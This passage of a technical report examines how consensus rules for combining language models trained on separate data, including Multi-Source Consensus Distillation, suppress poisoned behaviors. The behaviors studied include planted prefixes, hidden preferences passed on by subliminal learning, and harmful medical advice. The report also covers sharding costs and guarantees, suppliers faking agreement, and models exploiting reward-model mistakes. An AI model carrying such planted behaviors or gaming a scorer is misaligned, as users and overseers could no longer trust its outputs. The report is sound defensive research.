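One rule for the second stage takes the minimum of the teachers' probabilities for each token and rescales the results to sum to 1. The other, the base-relative rule, adjusts the base model's probability for each token. If every teacher raised that probability, the rule adds the smallest increase. If every teacher lowered it, the rule subtracts the smallest decrease. If the teachers moved it in different directions, the rule leaves it unchanged. It then rescales the resulting scores. With two teachers, a token's score before rescaling is the median of the base model's probability and the two teachers'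 probabilities.

Narang and colleagues give two examples with a vocabulary of three tokens.

| Example and token | Base model | Teacher 1 | Teacher 2 | Minimum rule | Base-relative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, a | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 1, b | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 1, c | 0.60 | 0 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 2, a | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 2, b | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
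| 2, c | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

In the first example, both teachers raised the probability of token a. The minimum rule gives a probability 1, while the base-relative rule leaves some probability on tokens that the teachers dispute. In the second, the teachers moved every token's probability in opposite directions. The minimum rule leaves b, which only the first teacher favors, tied for most likely after rescaling. The base-relative rule returns exactly the base model's distribution, so it works well only if the base model is an acceptable fallback.

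### Results in three settings

In the simplest test, two datasets of 1,000 examples both trained a model to end its answers with a joke, but one also trained it to begin with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". A student trained with the minimum rule ended 94.1% of its answers with a joke and never used either prefix. Consensus sampling, which works on complete answers, abstained on all 64 requests because each teacher began every answer with a prefix that the other would almost never write.

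The second test replaced the prefixes with hidden preferences. Each dataset combined joke examples with number sequences from a model instructed to favor pandas or eagles, and a filter removed any mention of the animal. A student trained with the base-relative rule kept the joke in 86.17% of answers. It named pandas 5.15% of the time, against the base model's 4.6%, and eagles slightly less often than the base model. In both tests, training on the pooled data or averaging the teachers' adapters also kept the jokes but left more of the unwanted behavior.

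The student shares a base model with its teachers, the condition for subliminal learning, so the teachers' traits could have reached it through the regenerated text. The low figure suggests they did not. But Narang and colleagues trained every model with LoRA, and Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning disappeared when they trained all the weights. The method may therefore have removed an effect that full fine-tuning would not have produced.

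The third test is the closest to practical use. Four teachers learned to classify requests to a voice assistant by intent, such as setting an alarm. Each also trained on answers to 7,049 medical questions. These answers were harmful for some teachers and sound for the others. Alone, the teachers trained on harmful answers gave bad medical advice in 49% to 58% of their answers, and the others did so in 2.5% to 6%. The table gives the number of bad answers out of 80.

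| Method | One bad teacher of four | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the pooled data | 17 | 19 | 34 |
| Averaging the adapters | 5 | 19 | 29 |
| Minimum rule | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Base-relative rule | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Student trained with the base-relative rule | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The students gave bad advice in 2.5% to 5.0% of answers and classified 86.4% to 87.5% of requests correctly, compared with 65.8% for the base model. Pooling and averaging classified requests about as accurately, so the students became safer with no measurable loss of accuracy. The method worked with three bad teachers because the base model gave bad advice only once in 80 answers, and a single sound teacher is enough to make the base-relative rule fall back on the base model. The minimum rule did less well. With one bad teacher, it produced slightly more bad answers than averaging, though the samples are too small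 to tell whether the difference is real.

With s = 1, consensus sampling answered only one or two of the 80 medical questions and gave no bad advice. With one bad teacher and s = 3, it answered 78 and gave bad advice once. The three sound teachers had trained on identical data with different random seeds, so their outputs overlapped far more than those of models from three real suppliers would.

Distilled students sometimes gave more harmful answers than their combined teachers. In a separate experiment, five teachers trained on separate shards of harmful medical data mixed with jokes, and a sixth trained on sound advice with jokes. Sampling with the base-relative rule produced bad medical advice in 5 of 320 answers, compared with 12 for the student distilled from it. The student also kept the joke less often, in 203 answers compared with 251. It still gave far fewer bad answers than averaging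 the six adapters, which produced 43, or pooling the data, which produced 28. Narang and colleagues caution that the runs differed in other ways, so distillation may not explain the whole difference.

None of these results comes with a guarantee. The theorem for consensus sampling covers complete answers, and no comparable theorem bounds how often a student model trained on token-by-token agreement will misbehave.

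### How many suppliers must agree

Requiring every teacher to agree loses any skill missing from one supplier's data. When only three of four datasets taught the joke, it appeared in none of 128 answers under the minimum rule. Narang and colleagues also tried a quorum, which scores each token by its q-th highest probability among the teachers. With q = 3, the joke appeared in 104 of 128 answers, and in 115 after distillation. None of the planted prefixes appeared in either case.

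A quorum also lets through unwanted behavior when enough models share it. In the medical test, which used a quorum of three among four teachers, 1 answer in 80 was bad with one bad teacher, 13 (16%) with two and 36 with three. The result with three is unsurprising, because three bad teachers form a quorum by themselves. The result with two is more worrying, because two fall short of it. This may happen because the teachers vote on each token given the text so far. Once an answer leans toward bad advice, a sound teacher may also assign a fairly high probability to a bad continuation.

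The threshold should be higher than the number of suppliers that share any one flaw, but no higher than the number that teach the useful skill. The builder doesn't know either number, so Narang and colleagues advise estimating both from what each supplier covers and where its data came from.

Suppliers may also teach the same thing in different words. When one dataset introduced its jokes with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", the minimum rule left only 5 jokes in 128 answers. Adding semantic smoothing raised this to 111. In this step, each teacher generates several short continuations, and a continuation's first token gains probability if another teacher's continuation is close in meaning. The test was easy because, before comparing continuations, the software cut any that began with a label down to the label alone. Longer answers would be much harder to match because the same thing can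 be said in many ways.

Counting suppliers also gives an attacker a reason to pose as several of them and fake agreement. Narang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and they did not test suppliers who know the rule and adapt their data to it. Even without an attacker, a builder who buys from four companies that resell the same collection effectively has one supplier.

### Flaws that models share

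Even honest suppliers may provide data with the same flaws. Narang and colleagues built their datasets to have different flaws, and they say their experiments do not establish how often flaws differ in data that suppliers collect independently.

Trained language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from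 different companies and had different architectures. Replacing weak models with stronger ones may therefore reduce the independence that the method relies on.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, although three different companies built the models. Some of the answers may have leaked into the training data, which could explain part of the correlation. The paper also suggests overlapping web text, similar training on human feedback and the shared transformer architecture as possible causes.

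Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gives a formula for errors that no agreement rule can catch, those in which every model gives the same wrong answer. Let a be the models' average accuracy, ρ the correlation between their errors, and c the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the most popular wrong answer. With M models, the probability of a unanimous error is

c^M · ∏ ((1 − a)κ + j) / (κ + j), where κ = 1/ρ − 1

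and the product runs from j = 0 to M − 1. For four models that are right 70% of the time, with c = 0.7, the result is 0.2% if their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 3.0%, about 15 times as high. Adding models helps much less when their errors are correlated, because the questions that defeat four of them tend to defeat the fifth.

In tests with models from different companies, Liu observed no unanimous errors on a set of competition mathematics problems, 3.0% on graduate-level science questions and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. On one mathematics competition, choosing the answer most models reached gave 56.7% accuracy, compared with 36.7% for a vote among repeated samples from a single model, which tends to repeat its own mistakes.

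These studies measure wrong answers to questions, so they apply only loosely to poisoned data. Models make the same factual mistakes partly because they were trained on the same web pages, whereas a trigger planted by one supplier is unlikely to appear in another's data. Shared errors threaten methods that rely on agreement more when the unwanted behavior comes from something all the models have in common.

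Earlier work on reward models, which score another model's answers during training, suggests that pretraining is one such source. A model trained to earn high scores often learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that combining several reward models reduced this exploitation, and did so more when they had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Some exploits still worked even with separate pretraining, because all the reward models made similar mistakes. The teachers in Multi-Source Consensus Distillation also differ only in fine-tuning.

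## What the design costs at language-model scale

Multi-Source Consensus Distillation uses a single student model to answer users, while voting, averaging and consensus sampling run every shard model for every answer. Running the models is one of four costs, and each grows differently with the number of shards.

Suppose an undivided model has N parameters and trains once on D tokens. A builder replaces it with k shard models of the same size, each trained once on D/k tokens. By a common approximation, a model performs about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token and 2 for each token it generates. The last column of the table assumes 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens, 20 shards and 2 bytes per parameter.

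| Cost | Undivided model | k shard models | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 6ND | k · 6N(D/k) = 6ND | 8.4 × 10²² operations either way |
| Storage | 2N bytes | 2kN bytes | 14 GB becomes 280 GB |
| Computation per generated token | 2N | 2kN | 14 billion operations become 280 billion |
| Prediction loss of each model | L(N, D) | L(N, D/k) | 2.06 becomes 2.20 |

### Training, storage and delay

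Training separate models can be faster than training one. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) trained eight language models on separate parts of a text collection. Separate models do not have to exchange updates, so they completed more training steps per second than one model spread over the same hardware. The gain was 5% with 125 million parameters per model and 33% with 1.3 billion. The largest single model needed 128 graphics processors at once, while the separate models could be trained one at a time on 16.

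Storage is a minor concern for 20 models, but 500 models of this size would take up 7 terabytes. Adapters avoid most of this storage because the system stores the base model once and adds only a small file per shard.

Answering is the larger burden. Generating T tokens with k models takes 2kNT operations, which equals the number used for all of training when T = 3D/k. In the example, an undivided model reaches that point after generating 6 trillion tokens, 20 shard models after 300 billion, and 500 after 12 billion.

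Voting also adds delay. Even with one processor per model, each token takes as long as the slowest model plus the time to collect the votes. Ghitu and Wicker consider the hardware needed to run 500 models in parallel infeasible for real-time use.

In another test by Shi and colleagues, a FlexOlmo model with three active experts used 2.5 times as much computation per token as an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, rather than three times as much, because the experts share attention blocks. It scored 52.8 on average, compared with 49.8 for an undivided model with the same training budget. But as explained earlier, the other experts cannot outvote a bad one when they are combined this way.

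### The loss from seeing less text

The fourth cost can be estimated from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its amount of training text. (Loss here is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better.) The best-known one is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 to more than 400 training runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 of those runs from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected formula is

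L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The first term is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text. The second shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows.

The following estimate is this report's own. The second term is 0.1815 for 7 billion parameters and the third is 0.0660 for 2 trillion tokens, so a single model trained on all the text has a loss of 2.06. Dividing the text into k equal shards changes only the third term, multiplying it by k^0.3658. That factor is 2.32 for 10 shards, 2.99 for 20 and 9.71 for 500.

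| Shards | Tokens per model | Loss of each model | Undivided model with the same loss | Loss if each model also shrinks to 1/k of the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 trillion | 2.06 | 7 billion parameters | 2.06 |
| 10 | 200 billion | 2.15 | 2.3 billion | 2.37 |
| 20 | 100 billion | 2.20 | 1.5 billion | 2.53 |
| 500 | 4 billion | 2.64 | 0.12 billion | – |

The fourth column gives the size of a model that would reach the same loss if it trained on all 2 trillion tokens. By this measure, a model trained on one of 20 shards predicts text about as well as a model a fifth of its size trained on all the data.

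The last column applies Wang and Feizi's approach for image classifiers, which shrinks the shard models to keep the total computation about the same. With language models of N/k parameters each, storage and computation per token match those of the undivided model, but the loss rises much further. The table omits the 500-shard case because models that small lie outside the range of the original data.

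Dividing the data among 10 or 20 shards raises the loss only modestly, partly because the undivided model trains on a lot of text for its size, 286 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit puts the compute-optimal ratio at about 20, in line with the original Chinchilla guidance, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports. If the same model had only 140 billion tokens, dividing them among ten shards would raise the loss by 0.23 instead of 0.09.

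Other fits give similar numbers. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the reconstructed data, and its coefficients give the same losses to two decimal places for 1, 10 and 500 shards. The uncorrected Chinchilla coefficients give a loss increase of 0.12 for ten shards. However, the 2026 paper found that more flexible statistical models predicted held-out runs better than this formula.

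The figure for 500 shards is the least reliable and probably too low, because each model would have only 0.57 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were far above what the formula predicts. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also reports that the formula fits poorly at extreme sizes, because it adds the effects of model size and amount of text without allowing for any interaction between them.

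A builder with so little text per model would train on it more than once. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied models with more parameters than training tokens. Ordinary training soon overfitted. With 8 to 16 passes over the data and a much stronger penalty on large weights, however, their best single model did as well as the standard recipe would with about twice the text. Sixteen passes take sixteen times the computation of one, so the total training computation would no longer stay the same. The better recipe could also improve the undivided model.

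### How much of the loss aggregation recovers

These losses are for individual models. Combining the models recovers some of the loss, but how much is unknown. In Wang and Feizi's test with 16 shards, a model trained on one shard was 42 percentage points less accurate than one trained on all the data, and voting recovered 7 of those points.

Li and colleagues made the closest measurement for language models, comparing an undivided model with ensembles of eight models of the same size, with the total number of training updates held equal. In one version, each model trained on a random eighth of the text, and in the others, each trained on one domain, such as court opinions or web text. "Shared start" means that the eight models began as copies of a single model that had done the first half of the training. The figures are average perplexities over 16 domains, eight of them absent from training.

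| Parameters per model | Undivided | Random shards, shared start | Domain shards, no shared start | Domain shards, shared start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 22.5 | 24.7 | 20.8 | 19.8 |
| 350 million | 18.5 | 21.5 | 18.3 | 16.7 |
| 750 million | 17.0 | 19.2 | 16.9 | 15.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 16.3 | 18.9 | 15.6 | 14.6 |

The models trained on random shards did worse than the undivided model at every size, although half of their training was undivided. Li and colleagues suspect that models trained on random parts of the same text make the same errors. Some of the gap may also come from the mix of text, since the undivided model saw equal amounts from each domain.

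Dividing the text by domain gave better results than not dividing it, even when the models had no shared starting point. But this result depends on an aggregation rule that offers no protection against a bad model. The system averages the models' probabilities, weighting each model by how well it has predicted similar text, so the legal model can supply almost the entire output on legal text. A vote with equal weights would limit that model's influence, but it would also let seven models that predict legal text poorly outvote the one that predicts it well.

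Kim and colleagues lowered the loss from 3.57 to 3.32 by averaging eight models, but each had trained on all the data, so such results are little help in judging how splitting the data affects loss. Lizzo and Heck add that sharding can make language models less fair, which a later method, FairSISA, is meant to correct after training.

### Starting from a base model

A shared base model removes most of the estimated increase in loss because the shard models no longer have to learn the language from their own shards. Suppose the base model trains on 1.9 trillion undivided tokens, and 20 copies then each train on a twentieth of the remaining 100 billion. Each copy has seen 1.905 trillion tokens and, by the formula, its loss is only 0.001 above that of the undivided model, compared with 0.13 when all the text is divided.

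The guarantee now covers 5% of the text. The formula also treats all text as interchangeable, so it understates the loss for any skill that a model can learn only from the divided text.

The choice of text for the base model matters too. Li and colleagues tried several for their smallest models, again spending half of a fixed training budget on the base model. With no shared base model, perplexity was 20.8. Training the base model on the same eight domains as the shards lowered it to 20.0, while C4's general web text lowered it only to 20.7 and JavaScript code raised it to 22.0. So the base model that helped most had already been trained on the data that the division was meant to isolate.

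That overlap makes deletion less effective. When Li and colleagues removed the model for a domain, perplexity on that domain rose by an average of 9.4 if the base model had been trained on the domain's text, and by 11.8 if it had been trained on C4. In practice, a base model usually adds training beyond what the builder could otherwise do, which these fixed-budget tests do not capture.

### Which guarantees a student inherits

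Distillation reduces the compute needed to answer to that of one model. If k shard models with N parameters each generate T tokens to train a student of the same size, generation takes 2kNT operations and training takes 6NT. Each token the student later generates saves 2(k − 1)N operations compared with running all the shard models. With 20 shards, distillation therefore reduces total compute once the student has generated about 1.2 times as many tokens as it trained on.

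*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that when the teacher's training counts toward the total training compute, ordinary training always produces a better model than distillation. The extra training is worthwhile here only because the teachers provide a guarantee.

Kim and colleagues distilled their eight models into a single model the size of one member and kept 83% of the improvement. They trained this student on a mixture of generated text and the original data, and they credit the mixture with preventing a collapse in quality. But a student that must preserve a guarantee cannot train on the original data, because those records would then influence it without passing through the aggregation rule.

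A distilled student keeps the full differential privacy guarantee, as PATE's student does, provided that the prompts used for distillation are public. A student trained on answers to prompts from the private records would learn directly from those prompts.

The student model has only a weak certificate against poisoning. Suppose the inputs are trusted, the student's training is deterministic, and every label comes from a vote with a known certified radius. If an attacker changes no more records than the smallest radius, every label stays the same, and so do the student's weights and its answer to any question. But a single close vote among a million labels can reduce the student's radius to zero. Leaving out the close votes does not solve this by itself, because the attacker may be able to change which votes count as close.

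For text, the smallest radius would usually be zero, because a student would train on every answer, including those with no guarantee. Even in the best of Ghitu and Wicker's three 20-shard systems, a plain vote would leave about 54 of every 1,000 answers with no guarantee for their first token.

Copying bounds add up similarly. If the combined system makes any answer at most 2^c times as probable as a safe model would, then it makes any set of n independently generated answers at most 2^(nc) times as probable. The bound for a student model trained on those answers is therefore nc bits. With 1,000 answers at one bit each, the bound is 1,000 bits, which is far too loose to rule out copying a passage.

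Exact unlearning generally requires a new student after each deletion, because the old one learned from answers that the deleted record may have influenced. In the example with 20 shards, retraining one shard model takes 4.2 × 10²¹ operations, a twentieth of full retraining. If the student trains on 100 billion generated tokens, generating them again takes another 2.8 × 10²² operations and training the new student takes 4.2 × 10²¹. The total is 3.6 × 10²², which reduces the saving from a factor of 20 to 2.3. The student doesn't need to be replaced if training is deterministic and every label has a radius of at least 1, because deleting one record then cannot change any label and retraining would produce the same student.

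The evidence for using consensus against unwanted behavior is empirical. In the test with planted prefixes, Narang and colleagues counted 305 jokes in 320 answers when the teachers generated text together and 301 for the student, and neither produced any prefixes. In the test with hidden animal preferences, the teachers' combined output named the two animals 1.56 percentage points more often than the base model did, and the student's output 0.55 points more often. In the voice-assistant test, there was no statistically clear difference between the students and their combined teachers, either in classifying requests or in giving bad medical advice.

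They also tested the combination step alone on larger commercial models, using prompts to give each copy a different animal preference. With Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the base-relative rule reduced the excess preference from 34–41% to 1.5%. The minimum rule often returned nothing, because the interface shows only the most probable tokens and the two copies' lists often had none in common.

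### The largest tests so far

Most language-model tests divide only the fine-tuning data or the examples in prompts. Among the works discussed here, Li and colleagues did the largest from-scratch training run on disjoint text, with eight domain models of 1.3 billion parameters each, or 10.4 billion in total. They measured how well the combined models predict text, but did not use voting or provide a privacy guarantee or poisoning certificate.

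Li and colleagues later trained 64 domain models with 22.4 billion parameters in total. They started new models from averages of earlier ones, so removing an early model would leave some of its data's influence in later models. None of the papers describes a commercial service that answers users with separately trained language models of this kind.

| Purpose | Protected unit | Guarantee | Largest language-model tests | Main cost |
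|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | One record, or a whole shard in PMixED | The unit changes the probability of any output by at most a small factor | 80 fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 small; 512 prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, with no reported ε | Privacy budget for every token |
| Deletion | One record in SISA, one owner's dataset in FlexOlmo | The system matches one that never had the data | FlexOlmo, 37 billion parameters, without router tuning for the full guarantee | Retraining, or extra experts to run for every token |
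| Resistance to poisoning | One training example | The answer stays the same up to a certified number of changes | 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model choosing tools; 20 copies of a 4-billion-parameter model writing text | Every model runs for every token, and certified passages are short |
| Limits on copying | One protected work | Copying is at most a stated factor more likely than without the work | CP-Fuse, two 7-billion-parameter models, with no factor fixed in advance | Two models per token, and a bound that weakens with length |
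| Suppression of unwanted behavior | One model or supplier | For complete answers, a limit on risk relative to the safest models; none for a student | Students with 7 to 8 billion parameters; the combination step alone on Kimi K2.6 | Abstention, or loss of skills that few suppliers teach |
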